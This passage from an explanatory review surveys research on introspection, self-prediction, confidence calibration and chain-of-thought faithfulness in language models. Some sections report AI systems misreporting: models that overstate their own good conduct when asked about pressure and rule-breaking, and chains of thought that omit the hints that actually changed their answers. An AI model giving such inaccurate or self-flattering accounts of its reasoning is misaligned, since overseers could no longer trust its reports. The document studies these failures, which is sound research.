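where H is the share of old words that the person correctly calls old, and F is the share of new words that they wrongly call old. The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Someone with H = 84% and F = 16% gets a d′ of about 2, while someone with 69% and 31% gets about 1.

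Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau proposed a second measure, meta-d′, which is calculated from a person's confidence ratings. It is the d′ that would produce those ratings if the person used all the evidence behind their answers when judging their confidence. Suppose meta-d′ is 1 for both of these people, so their confidence is about equally informative. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is then 0.5 for the person with the better memory and 1 for the person with the poorer memory, who is therefore better at self-monitoring relative to the evidence they have.

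A person could get a ratio of 1 without inspecting their own memory, if both their answers and their confidence depended only on how familiar each word felt.

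## What a report must satisfy to count as introspection

Researchers disagree about what a self-report needs, besides being true, to count as introspection. Several have argued about this using the same example, in which a language model has to say whether its sampling temperature is high or low.

Sampling temperature controls how random a model's output is. At the end of each forward pass, software outside the network turns the scores of the possible next tokens into probabilities:

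pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature. Suppose one token scores 3 points higher than another. At a temperature of 0.5 the software is about 400 times as likely to pick the higher-scoring token, but at 1.5 it is only about 7 times as likely. Low temperatures therefore give predictable text and high temperatures give stranger text. Whoever runs the model chooses T, and the network never receives it as an input.

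### A causal link between state and report

The most permissive definition comes from Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They call this definition lightweight because it doesn't require the model to observe its own workings directly.

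Even this definition excludes many reports. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process, the model wrote that it had read the poem aloud several times, which it had no way of doing. Some of its other remarks could be loosely true, such as the one about choosing a simple rhyme scheme, since the rhyme in the first two lines probably influenced the later ones. But Comșa and Shanahan do not consider the account introspection, because the model was most likely imitating how human writers talk about their poems.

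People don't have a sampling temperature, so a model can't report its own by imitating them. It can't have learned the answer in training either, since the setting can change with every request. When asked directly to estimate its temperature, the older Gemini Pro 1.0 usually denied having one, and sometimes confused it with body temperature. It did better when the prompt told it to write a sentence about elephants and then judge its temperature from the sentence. At 0.5 it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth", called this simple and factual, and answered LOW. At 1.5 it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents", and answered HIGH.

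Comșa and Shanahan accept these answers as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the style of the sentence, the model reasoned about the style, and that reasoning produced the answer. They chose the examples to illustrate their definition and didn't measure how often the model was right.

### Doing better than an outsider

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that this definition would count someone as introspecting when they learn from a thermometer that they have a fever. The fever causes the reading and the reading causes the report, but anyone else in the room could read the thermometer too.

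One proposal is that introspection must give a system information about its internal states more reliably than any process available to an outsider that uses the same amount of computation or less. An outsider could estimate a model's temperature by asking for a hundred sentences about elephants and seeing how much they varied, but this would take far more computation than judging one sentence. If a model could read its temperature from its internal configuration, and an outsider needed much more computation to find it, the model would be introspecting. Judging the temperature from the style of a sentence doesn't qualify, because an outsider can do that with no more computation than the model.

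Song and colleagues ran two experiments on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the first, they asked each model for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). They ran each of the nine prompts three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, for a total of 567 attempts per model. Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. Three of the four also reported high temperatures more often for the imaginary creatures than for elephants.

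The second experiment used only the sentences from temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above, so guessing would be right about half the time. It compared three kinds of judgement:

- **Self-reflection:** a model wrote a sentence and judged its own temperature in the same response.
- **Within-model prediction:** the same model, in a new conversation, saw the sentence and a description of the prompt.
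- **Across-model prediction:** a different model saw the same sentence and description.

Models did no better than guessing, whether they reflected on their own sentences or predicted the temperature used to generate a given sentence. Self-reflection was also no more accurate than prediction by other models.

These results are a problem for the temperature example even under the lightweight definition. If a model asked for a crazy sentence would answer HIGH at any temperature, its answer is sometimes correct but depends little on the temperature. The experiment also can't show whether a model that did well would be using the same clues as an outsider, because the models tested had no useful knowledge of their temperature.

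An online essay, *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, describes how a model might better judge its own temperature. Before each token appears, the network's activations contain something close to a prediction of it. Later forward passes could compare these predictions with the tokens the software picked, and frequent mismatches would suggest a high temperature. But the predictions become nearly complete only in the later layers, so the network has few layers left to make the comparison and turn it into an answer. The essay concludes that temperature is a poor test of introspection.

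### Four conditions for introspective awareness

Lindsey sets four conditions: accuracy, grounding, internality and metacognitive representation. Grounding means the report depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different report.

Internality means that this causal influence does not pass through the model's own output. Lindsey doesn't count it as introspective awareness if a model notices from its strange earlier replies that someone has manipulated it, though noticing this may be useful. The elephant reports fail for the same reason. A strict reading of this condition rules out every temperature report, because temperature affects the network only through the tokens the software picks. A looser reading would allow a model to compare those tokens with its earlier predictions, which an outsider can't find in the text.

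Lindsey's criterion of metacognitive representation requires the model to represent an internal state as its own, for instance as "a thought about love", before or while reporting it. As an example of a report that fails this criterion, Lindsey imagines researchers stimulating a network so that it tends to produce the word "love", then asking what it is thinking about. The model might begin "I am thinking about", as the question invites, and then write "love" because of the stimulation. The report would be accurate and would depend on the internal state, but the model wouldn't have registered anything about that state before finishing the sentence.

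Lindsey looked for metacognitive representation by adding known concepts to models' activations and asking whether the models noticed an unexpected thought. Adding the concept "love" doesn't in itself make a model say "yes", so the model has to do something more with the information to give that answer. Lindsey acknowledges that these experiments provide only indirect evidence of metacognitive representation.

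### A rule that reports without monitoring

According to Singh and colleagues, a model might answer such a question correctly without introspecting. They require both privileged access and second-order computation, in which the report comes from a representation about another of the model's representations.

Some researchers think privileged access isn't enough for introspection, because language models use their activations for everything they do. For example, a model uses its activations to judge whether a film review is positive, but people don't normally call this introspection.

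Their main example is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number passes a threshold. The number is the norm of a list of activations, which measures its overall size:

‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + hₙ²)

Suppose the norm is usually about 50, tampering raises it to about 70, and the threshold is 60. The rule will be right every time. Its report depends on the activations, and an outsider couldn't infer it from the text. But the rule only produces a fixed sentence when the norm is above the threshold, and it would work the same way if that sentence were about something unrelated.

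A network could contain a similar switch for temperature that output HIGH whenever too many recent tokens had been unlikely. To distinguish this switch from a real monitor, researchers could run the model at a low temperature and replace some of its tokens with unlikely ones. The switch would still output HIGH. Given enough evidence, a system that represented its temperature should be able to detect that the unlikely tokens had a different cause.

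Singh and colleagues suggest similar tests for the threshold rule, such as raising the norm without tampering, or tampering without raising it. They would also check whether the network uses the signal for other purposes, such as hedging its answers. They don't offer a decisive test, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. Their own experiments check a weaker condition, and a model could pass them without second-order computation.

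A switch and a monitor may well differ only in degree. If the same signal also led the model to recheck its arithmetic and warn the user that its wording might be erratic, calling the signal a switch would explain less of what it did.

### If people know their own minds by inference

The stricter conditions fit the view that introspection is an inner sense, with which people observe their own mental states somewhat as they see a room. The philosophers David Armstrong and William Lycan defended versions of this view. Peter Carruthers argues instead that people work out their own thoughts using the same abilities they use to work out other people's. Alex Byrne argues that people can find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. For example, someone asked whether they believe it is raining can look out of the window.

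If people know their own minds in these ways, a test that requires a dedicated inner monitor is too strict, because people would fail it too. A model that infers its temperature from its own sentence would be doing something like what Carruthers describes. Comșa and Shanahan say their definition fits such accounts, though they take no position on which account is right about people. Byrne's procedure is less useful for temperature, because a model can't work out the setting from facts about elephants.

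Singh and colleagues accept that the inferential view is easier to satisfy. They reply that this view does not motivate claims that models have developed introspective awareness, and that such claims suggest a special capacity to inspect hidden states.

The inferential view can also allow for the privileged access that Morris and colleagues found in people. A person could get it by inferring from extra evidence, such as words they had said only in their head. Comșa and Shanahan point out that a model could likewise write its sample sentence in a hidden chain of thought. Song and colleagues answer that an outsider could prompt the model for another sentence and judge that. This reply works for temperature, which stays the same until someone changes it, but is less convincing for a passing state that might be gone by the next prompt.

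### Whether there is anyone to introspect

In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues that language models lack the lasting subject that introspection needs. Introspection takes time, so whoever has a thought must still be there to report it. Memories, beliefs and intentions link a person's earlier and later states, but the turns of a chatbot conversation are linked by a written record, and a different computer may process each one. Zakharova compares a model's talk about itself to the diary of a fictional character, which can be full of self-examination even though the character doesn't exist.

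Comșa and Shanahan had considered a similar worry, that any model could continue another model's conversation as if it had written the earlier replies, so they asked for the sentence and the judgement in a single response. That helps somewhat, because activations as well as text link the forward passes within a response, but it isn't obvious how much continuity introspection needs.

Zakharova concedes that some readers will accept a subject that lasts for only one forward pass, and offers them a separate argument based on the work of the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker. A person who feels hungry might be mistaken about the feeling, but can't sensibly wonder whether someone else is feeling it. A model that judges an elephant sentence could just as well be judging another model's sentence, so the question of whose temperature is high does make sense. This argument is strong against the temperature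 example but weaker against reports based on activations that only the reporting network has. Philosophers also still dispute whether human introspection is always immune to this kind of mistake.

No score on a temperature test could answer the objection about a lasting subject, because a model could be right every time and still lack one. The objection matters for whether an accurate report amounts to self-knowledge, but much less for a bank deciding whether it can rely on its loan model's report about a refusal.

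### What researchers can test

| Requirement | Who sets it | How to test it with temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Comșa and Shanahan; Lindsey | Compare the reports with the real settings |
| Causal link | Comșa and Shanahan; Lindsey | Change the setting, keep the prompt the same, and see whether the reports change |
| Advantage over outsiders | Song and colleagues | Give other models the same text and compare their accuracy |
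| Internal route | Lindsey | Not possible on a strict reading, because temperature acts only through the output |
| Second-order computation | Singh and colleagues | Separate the temperature from the cues that usually accompany it, and look for other uses of the signal |
| Lasting subject | Zakharova | No agreed experiment |

A model's advantage over outsiders is easier to disprove than to prove. One outsider that does as well with the same resources is enough to disprove it, but a model that outperforms every outsider tested might still do worse than an untested one.

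*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) requires only privileged access, meaning that the model has information about itself that an outsider who sees only the input and output text lacks. It does not compare how much computation the model and the outsider need. A model's report of its sampling temperature is a poor candidate for introspection by this standard, because temperature's effects show up in the text.

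They therefore built a test in which the text provides no clues. A model had to repeat the same sentence for 50 turns and try to maximize a score from 0 to 100, without being told what the score measured. In one version, the score was higher the more positive the model's internal representation of the sentence was, according to a probe of its activations. Other versions rewarded negativity or gave random scores. With emotionally neutral sentences and activations from the middle layer, the probe's measure of positivity drifted upwards under all three scoring schemes, so the feedback can't explain most of the change. Across four models and three sets of sentences, Aoki and colleagues found some statistically significant effects of feedback, but they were small and inconsistent. The test required models to control their activations, which may be harder than reporting them, so a model could fail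 it and still be able to introspect.

Researchers can also look for the causal link inside the network. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, define introspection as a self-report that is accurate and arises from the process it describes. They test whether a report arises from that process by measuring whether the same network components contribute to both a decision and the report about it. Their method could detect a shared cause, but the threshold rule also has a shared cause, so detecting one wouldn't satisfy Singh and colleagues.

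Some disagreements are about which facts a model should report. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) defines introspection as hidden reasoning about a model's own policy, meaning how it tends to respond, and reports that leading models have privileged access to their own policies. Lindsey prefers to call knowledge of one's own likely responses "self-modelling" and to reserve "introspection" for access to internal states. A model that correctly predicted its next sentence could therefore pass a test of introspection under the first definition without being tested for introspection under Lindsey's.

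## Asking a model to predict its own answers and errors

One way to test a model's self-knowledge is to ask what it would do in some situation, then put it in that situation. The prediction is a self-report that researchers can check against the model's behaviour, so they don't need access to its internals.

### The self-prediction test

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version of this test that several later studies build on or criticize. Suppose a prompt asks a model to complete a sentence that begins "Near the summits of Mount". Researchers quote this prompt to the model and ask what the second character of its response would be. In a separate conversation, they give it the prompt itself, at temperature 0 so that it picks its most likely answer. If the model writes "Fuji", the correct prediction was "u".

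The question is about a property of the response because a model asked for the response itself could ignore the hypothetical wording and complete the sentence. Other questions in the study are about whether the model would answer with an even number or choose the option that brings in more money. The model has to predict without a chain of thought, because otherwise it could write out its answer and identify the property from the text.

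A model can score well at predicting its own answers by always guessing the most common one. If it completes number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, predicting "even" every time will score 80%. Binder and colleagues therefore counted self-prediction as successful only if it beat this strategy.

The Situational Awareness Dataset, a 2024 benchmark by Rudolf Laine and colleagues, tests a wider range of what a model might know about itself and its circumstances. According to Lindsey, several models tested on it, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, predicted their own outputs somewhat well.

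### The cross-prediction control

A model may predict its own answers more accurately than a method that always guesses the most common answer, but this is still weak evidence of self-knowledge. Almost any model could predict that the second digit of its answer to 9 × 4 would be 6. A loan model might correctly predict 95% of its own decisions by using information about which applicants lenders usually refuse, and another model with the same information could predict them just as well.

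Researchers can test whether a model has privileged access to information about itself by using a cross-prediction control. A second model learns about the first model's behaviour from the same examples the first was given, then tries to predict that behaviour. If both models correctly predict 95% of the first model's loan decisions, the first has shown no privileged access. If the first does better, it may have information about itself that the examples don't contain. Nisbett and Wilson applied the same standard to people when they compared people's explanations of their own behaviour with observers' explanations.

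The second model could also do worse because it is less capable. Binder and colleagues dealt with this by having each model in a pair predict the other.

### Training models to predict themselves

Before fine-tuning, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as guessing the most common answer would. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on six datasets not used in training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. They also trained other models on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour.

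| Model to predict | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy of the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

GPT-4o was the more capable model, so lack of ability is unlikely to explain why it didn't predict Llama well. Lack of data doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

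The trained models could also estimate, to some extent, how likely their different answers were. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second character 70% of the time. In a test with sequences of animals, self-prediction training reduced Llama's average error on such probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7, while a different model trained to predict Llama still had an average error of 21.3. The training examples contained only the most likely answers, not their probabilities.

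In another experiment, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed how it responded to other prompts too. None of the new examples asked it to predict anything. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the model had only memorized facts about its old behaviour, its predictions should have matched the old behaviour more often.

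Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, with early layers working out the start of the response, "Fuji", and later layers extracting its second letter, "u". This would explain why the models failed when the response was long, since a single forward pass may not be able to simulate that much text. When predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

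The advantage over other models also disappeared on a more practical task, predicting whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change a model's answer. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, training improved performance only on a task about predicting tokens, which closely resembled the training. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks their models succeeded at have no practical use, since anyone who wants to know the second character of a response can just run the prompt.

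### Whether similar models predict each other

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) offers another explanation for this kind of advantage. Models predict similar models well, and every model is most similar to itself. GPT-4o may have predicted Llama badly because different companies trained them on different data. A fairer comparison would use a near-copy of Llama as the outside predictor.

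Song and colleagues tested this idea on grammar, using pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model's implicit preference between two sentences is

Δ = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

where P(S) is the probability that the model would produce sentence S. The researchers can calculate this exactly for open models. They also asked each model in words which sentence was better English, and measured how strongly it favoured one reply over the other. If a model can introspect on its implicit preferences, its replies should track its own Δ better than they track the Δ of a near-copy.

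The study tested 21 models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights, some of which differed only in the random numbers training started from. The models usually identified the grammatical sentence by either method. But on the 294 pairs that caused some disagreement, the correlation between a model's replies and its own Δ never exceeded 0.25. Its replies correlated about as well with the preferences of near-copies, and after adjusting for similarity between models, the researchers did not find that replies matched a model's own preferences any better than those of other models.

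A second experiment, on choosing the next word, gave the same result. It included nonsense sentences and random strings of words, which have no correct next word for all the models to agree on.

These results are consistent with those of Binder and colleagues, whose models also did badly before training. Song and colleagues didn't train their models, and acknowledge that other settings, such as larger closed models, might produce a positive result. A model's probability for a whole sentence may also be unusually hard to report, because the model never needs to compare two such probabilities when it writes. But the objection weakens the comparison between Llama and GPT-4o. Repeating that experiment with two models that differed only in their random starting point would be a much better test of privileged access.

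Similarity matters less to the experiment on changed behaviour, which didn't depend on a second model. The dispute over that experiment is mostly about what to call the ability. Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better than others can, and attributes this to their access to the abstractions they have learned. A model could use these to work out what it would say without being aware of how it was processing the prompt.

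More recent models show some advantage in predicting themselves even without special training. *Me, Myself, and π* tested them on four tasks, including predicting a particular word of their response and identifying which of several similar prompts had produced it. On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (p = 0.021). *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations helped observers predict its behaviour more than explanations from other model families did. Neither study compared models with near-copies of themselves, so similarity could account for both results.

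### Predicting how often a model misbehaves

A developer probably cares more about how often a model gives in to pressure, breaks a company's rules or lies than about the second character of its response. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can predict such tendencies in themselves. They used nine evaluations and nine models from six labs, and ran three of the models both with and without reasoning.

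In one evaluation, a model answered exam questions and the user then disputed its correct answers. The researchers measured how often the model gave in on each exam subject and asked it to predict these rates. They scored it by the correlation between the predicted and actual rates, so a model that predicted the same rate for every subject would score zero. Llama 3.3 70B did this, predicting that it would never give in.

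Blandfort and Pawar repeated the questions with more information, and compared each model's predictions with others that required no self-knowledge.

| Information available | Model's predictions about itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 when asked about AI agents in general |
| The model's measured behaviour in other conditions | +0.19 | +0.28 for an outside model with the same record |
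| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 when asked about AI agents in general |

The outside model was Claude Sonnet 4, and its lead over the models' own predictions was statistically significant. The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 in the last row was not significant, but removing the model from the question clearly didn't make the predictions worse. The average of the other models' predictions about themselves from the exact questions predicted the target model better still, at +0.35. The average of the other models' actual behaviour, which didn't require asking the target model anything, reached +0.53.

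If all models behaved alike, self-knowledge would add little to a model's predictions of its own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour could not be explained by the behaviour of other models. They put it at about 4% of the variation in which exam subjects a model found hard, but most of the variation in how it followed rules in long customer-service tasks. Self-knowledge could have added a lot in those tasks, but the models still predicted their own behaviour badly. This may be partly because they saw only the opening situation, and a long interaction is hard to forecast.

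On evaluations where a high rate was harmful, models given only a description consistently predicted lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general, by about 15 percentage points. A model's assurance that it wouldn't misbehave is therefore weak evidence, and a developer may learn more by asking it what a typical AI agent would do.

The frontier models were not detectably better at reporting on themselves than the smaller ones, but the study was too small to rule out a modest improvement. Fine-tuning four models on records of their own behaviour taught them to make some narrow predictions. It also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before fine-tuning.

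Blandfort and Pawar suggest that training worked better for Binder and colleagues because a forward pass that begins a response already represents something about the next few characters, which the model can learn to report. No single forward pass represents how often the model gives in across hundreds of conversations, so the model would have to learn that rate much as it learns facts about anything else.

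### Calibration and discrimination

Models can also predict whether their answers will be right. Researchers score these predictions on calibration and discrimination. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. It discriminates well if it is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

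Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. Model X reports 60% confidence every time. Model Y reports 99% confidence in its 60 right answers and 90% in its 40 wrong ones.

| Measure | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (0 is best) | 0 | 36.6 percentage points |
| AUROC (1 is best) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score (0 is best) | 0.24 | 0.32 |

To find the calibration error, researchers group answers by stated confidence, compare each group's confidence with the share that were right, and average the gaps. Model Y is off by 1 point on 60 answers and by 90 points on 40, so its error is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 90 = 36.6. AUROC measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The Brier score reflects both qualities:

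Brier score = average of (c − z)²

where c is the confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Model X is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. Model Y is very overconfident, yet a user who learned the pattern could trust every answer given at 99% and reject every answer given at 90%. Model X's calibration requires only information about its average score, whereas Model Y's confidence must reflect some information about individual answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a case like Model X to argue for reporting both measures.

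### From trivia to open conjectures

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions when the questions were suitably formatted. They also trained models to estimate, before answering, the probability that they knew the answer. The models produced these estimates through an extra output added to the network rather than in writing.

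Their largest model estimated an 18% chance that it knew which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. When the researchers added a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the estimate rose to 78%. After the model was trained only on trivia, its estimates had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on predicting the last word of a passage.

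Kadavath and colleagues recognized that the model might be learning how hard a question is in general, rather than whether it knew the answer. To check, they compared two models of the same design that had learned from different text, using questions that only one of them could answer. On questions that only the first model got right, its average estimate was 46% and the second model's was 41%. On questions that only the second got right, the second's average was 48% and the first's was 41%. The estimates therefore contained a little information specific to each model.

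Much more capable models can still be badly calibrated. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. The researchers removed 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. On the remaining 87, the model's average confidence was 61.7%, but it settled only 9 (10.3%). Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time.

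The model was much better at distinguishing the conjectures it would settle from those it would not, with an AUROC of 0.714. It settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it had given at least a 75% chance of settling, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use these estimates to decide what to try first, but not to predict how many problems the model would settle. The selection of conjectures may have exaggerated the overconfidence, because a model that selects problems it rates as solvable will tend to pick ones whose difficulty it has underestimated.

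Related versions of the model had very different calibration on other tasks. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested question answering by AI agents and found that GPT-5.6 Sol reported about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), its average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. Most models from a month earlier were overconfident on the portraits, by up to 29 points.

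Task difficulty may be part of the explanation. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that overconfidence increased as one of its tasks became harder, so good calibration on one task is poor evidence that a model will be well calibrated on another. More capable models are not always better calibrated either. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Two of the models had better Brier scores than the human tester.

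### Choices instead of stated confidence

A model might state a confidence level only because people write such numbers in similar situations. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided this problem by borrowing from research on animals, which can't describe their confidence but can decline a difficult test. Ackerman designed two games in which a model needs information about itself to choose well.

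In the Delegate Game, a model answers each question itself or passes it to a teammate, aiming to get as many right as possible as a team. The model has already seen how often the teammate is right. A model that can judge its own knowledge should give the teammate the questions it would get wrong itself. Ackerman compared the model's choices with its results on the same questions in an earlier test, after adjusting for signs of difficulty such as topic, length and human ratings.

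Many of the models, which were released in 2024 and 2025, tended to keep the questions they could answer, and newer models did so more. But the correlation was weak, at most 0.3 after the adjustments. It reached nearly 0.5 when Ackerman compared the models' choices with the spread of their probabilities over the possible answers, instead of with whether they had been right. This measure is fairer to a model that correctly detects its own certainty but is certain of a wrong answer.

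The models often relied on misleading signs of difficulty. Several were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, even though they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose well enough for the team to beat its better member, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two sets of questions.

In the Second Chance Game, a model sees a question it answered earlier and has to give a different answer. It can't see its earlier answer, so it has to predict what it would have said. For comparison, Ackerman also told models that their response had been lost and asked them to choose again. Many models changed their answers more often when they were required to than when they were simply asked to choose again, but even the best achieved only about half the improvement that perfect self-prediction would have produced.

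A model could also change its answer by choosing at random or picking something implausible. Ackerman checked for these strategies and for deliberate randomness. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both sets of multiple-choice questions that none of these strategies could explain.

These games are better evidence than a stated percentage, because the model has to use the information to choose. But adjusting for a list of difficulty cues is a weaker control than comparing the model with a second model, which might pick up on cues that no researcher thought to list.

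### Why good calibration need not involve introspection

A model can be well calibrated just by recognizing hard questions. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) makes this point about models that learn to report lower confidence when a question looks difficult. Such models give more useful answers but may have learned nothing about themselves. Koriat raised the same problem about people's estimates of their own memory.

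Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, looked for self-knowledge beyond this shared sense of difficulty. They asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, then tested whether they could. When one model said it could answer a question and another said it couldn't, the first was hardly more likely than the second to answer correctly.

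They also asked some models the same question 20 times and measured confidence as the share of "yes" replies. In six of seven comparisons, the consensus of all the models predicted a model's success better than its own confidence did, and the seventh was almost a tie. On general-knowledge questions, for instance, Claude 3 Haiku's confidence in itself had an AUROC of 0.622, compared with 0.750 for the consensus.

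On one set of maths problems, a model's confidence seemed to give some information about its own ability. But Moran and Whiting read the responses and found that reasoning models often solved the problem before saying whether they could. This is a good way to find out, and it would benefit a user, but a model can do it without knowing its abilities in advance.

A more capable model can judge whether another model's answers are correct better than that model can. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to judge whether answers were correct. Qwen judged Llama's answers more accurately than Llama did, probably because Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly.

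However, a test can miss real self-knowledge when different models find the same questions hard. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) used probes to predict from a model's activations whether it would answer correctly. Probes of other models' activations usually predicted this about as well. But the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions, so an accurate prediction for one model was usually accurate for the others too.

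When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions where the models' results differed, probes of a model's own activations did about 5% better than probes of another model's on factual questions, but no better in maths. This makes sense if success on factual questions depends on which facts a particular model has learned, while any model can detect the difficulty of a maths problem from its text. The probes show that a model's activations contain information about its likely success, but not that the model can use this information in a report.

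Training a model to judge its accuracy may teach it to judge something else. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73, although the researchers read the trained confidence from a probe and the untrained confidence from written replies. On questions close to the training data, confidence tracked accuracy. On less familiar topics, it mostly tracked how consistently the model would choose the same answer:

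consistency = 1 − H / log M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how widely they are spread. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. Its consistency is about 0.88, whether the favoured option is right or wrong. A model that uses consistency to judge its accuracy will notice when it is wavering between answers, but it will miss the errors it makes with conviction.

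How consistently a model answers a question is a fact about the model, unlike which answer is correct, so a model that could tell how much its answers would vary would know something about itself. But different models may give inconsistent answers to the same questions, so this result would need a cross-prediction control before it could count as evidence of privileged access.

Some evidence also suggests that a model's stated confidence has an internal source. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that models evaluate an answer as they produce it, store the result in their activations, and retrieve it when asked how confident they are. The stored result included information beyond the probabilities of the answer's tokens. This suggests a causal link between an internal state and the report, which some definitions of introspection require. However, if that state mostly reflects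 how hard the question is for everyone, an outsider could predict the model's errors as well as the model can.

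## Changing the input to check an explanation

Researchers can check a reason a model gives for its answer by changing the part of the input that the reason refers to and seeing whether the answer changes. They call the changed input a counterfactual, and they call an explanation faithful to the degree that it matches what caused the answer.

### The hint test

In a hint test, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the model's explanation of its answer includes it. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The researchers ask the question again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the remark probably caused the switch, and a faithful account of the model's reasoning should include it.

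Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing hints, such as an answer attributed to an authority, and found that these shifted models' answers without appearing in their chains of thought. Nisbett and Wilson's word-pair experiment introduced a cause in much the same way but could only show its effect on a group, whereas a language model can answer the same question with and without the hint.

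In 2025 Anthropic tested six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged this in its chain of thought 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

Young repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 open-weight reasoning models that were newer or less studied. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same randomly chosen wrong answer. A hint counted as influential only if the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought presented the answer as depending on the hint.

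| What the hint claimed | Influenced answers where the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question gave this as the correct answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had found this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% |

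The sixth hint moved the suggested answer to the top of the list and changed too few answers to compare. Across the other five, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the cases where it had influenced them. They acknowledged information that looked like cheating more often than social pressure. Individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models didn't consistently score higher.

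### What counts as acknowledging a hint

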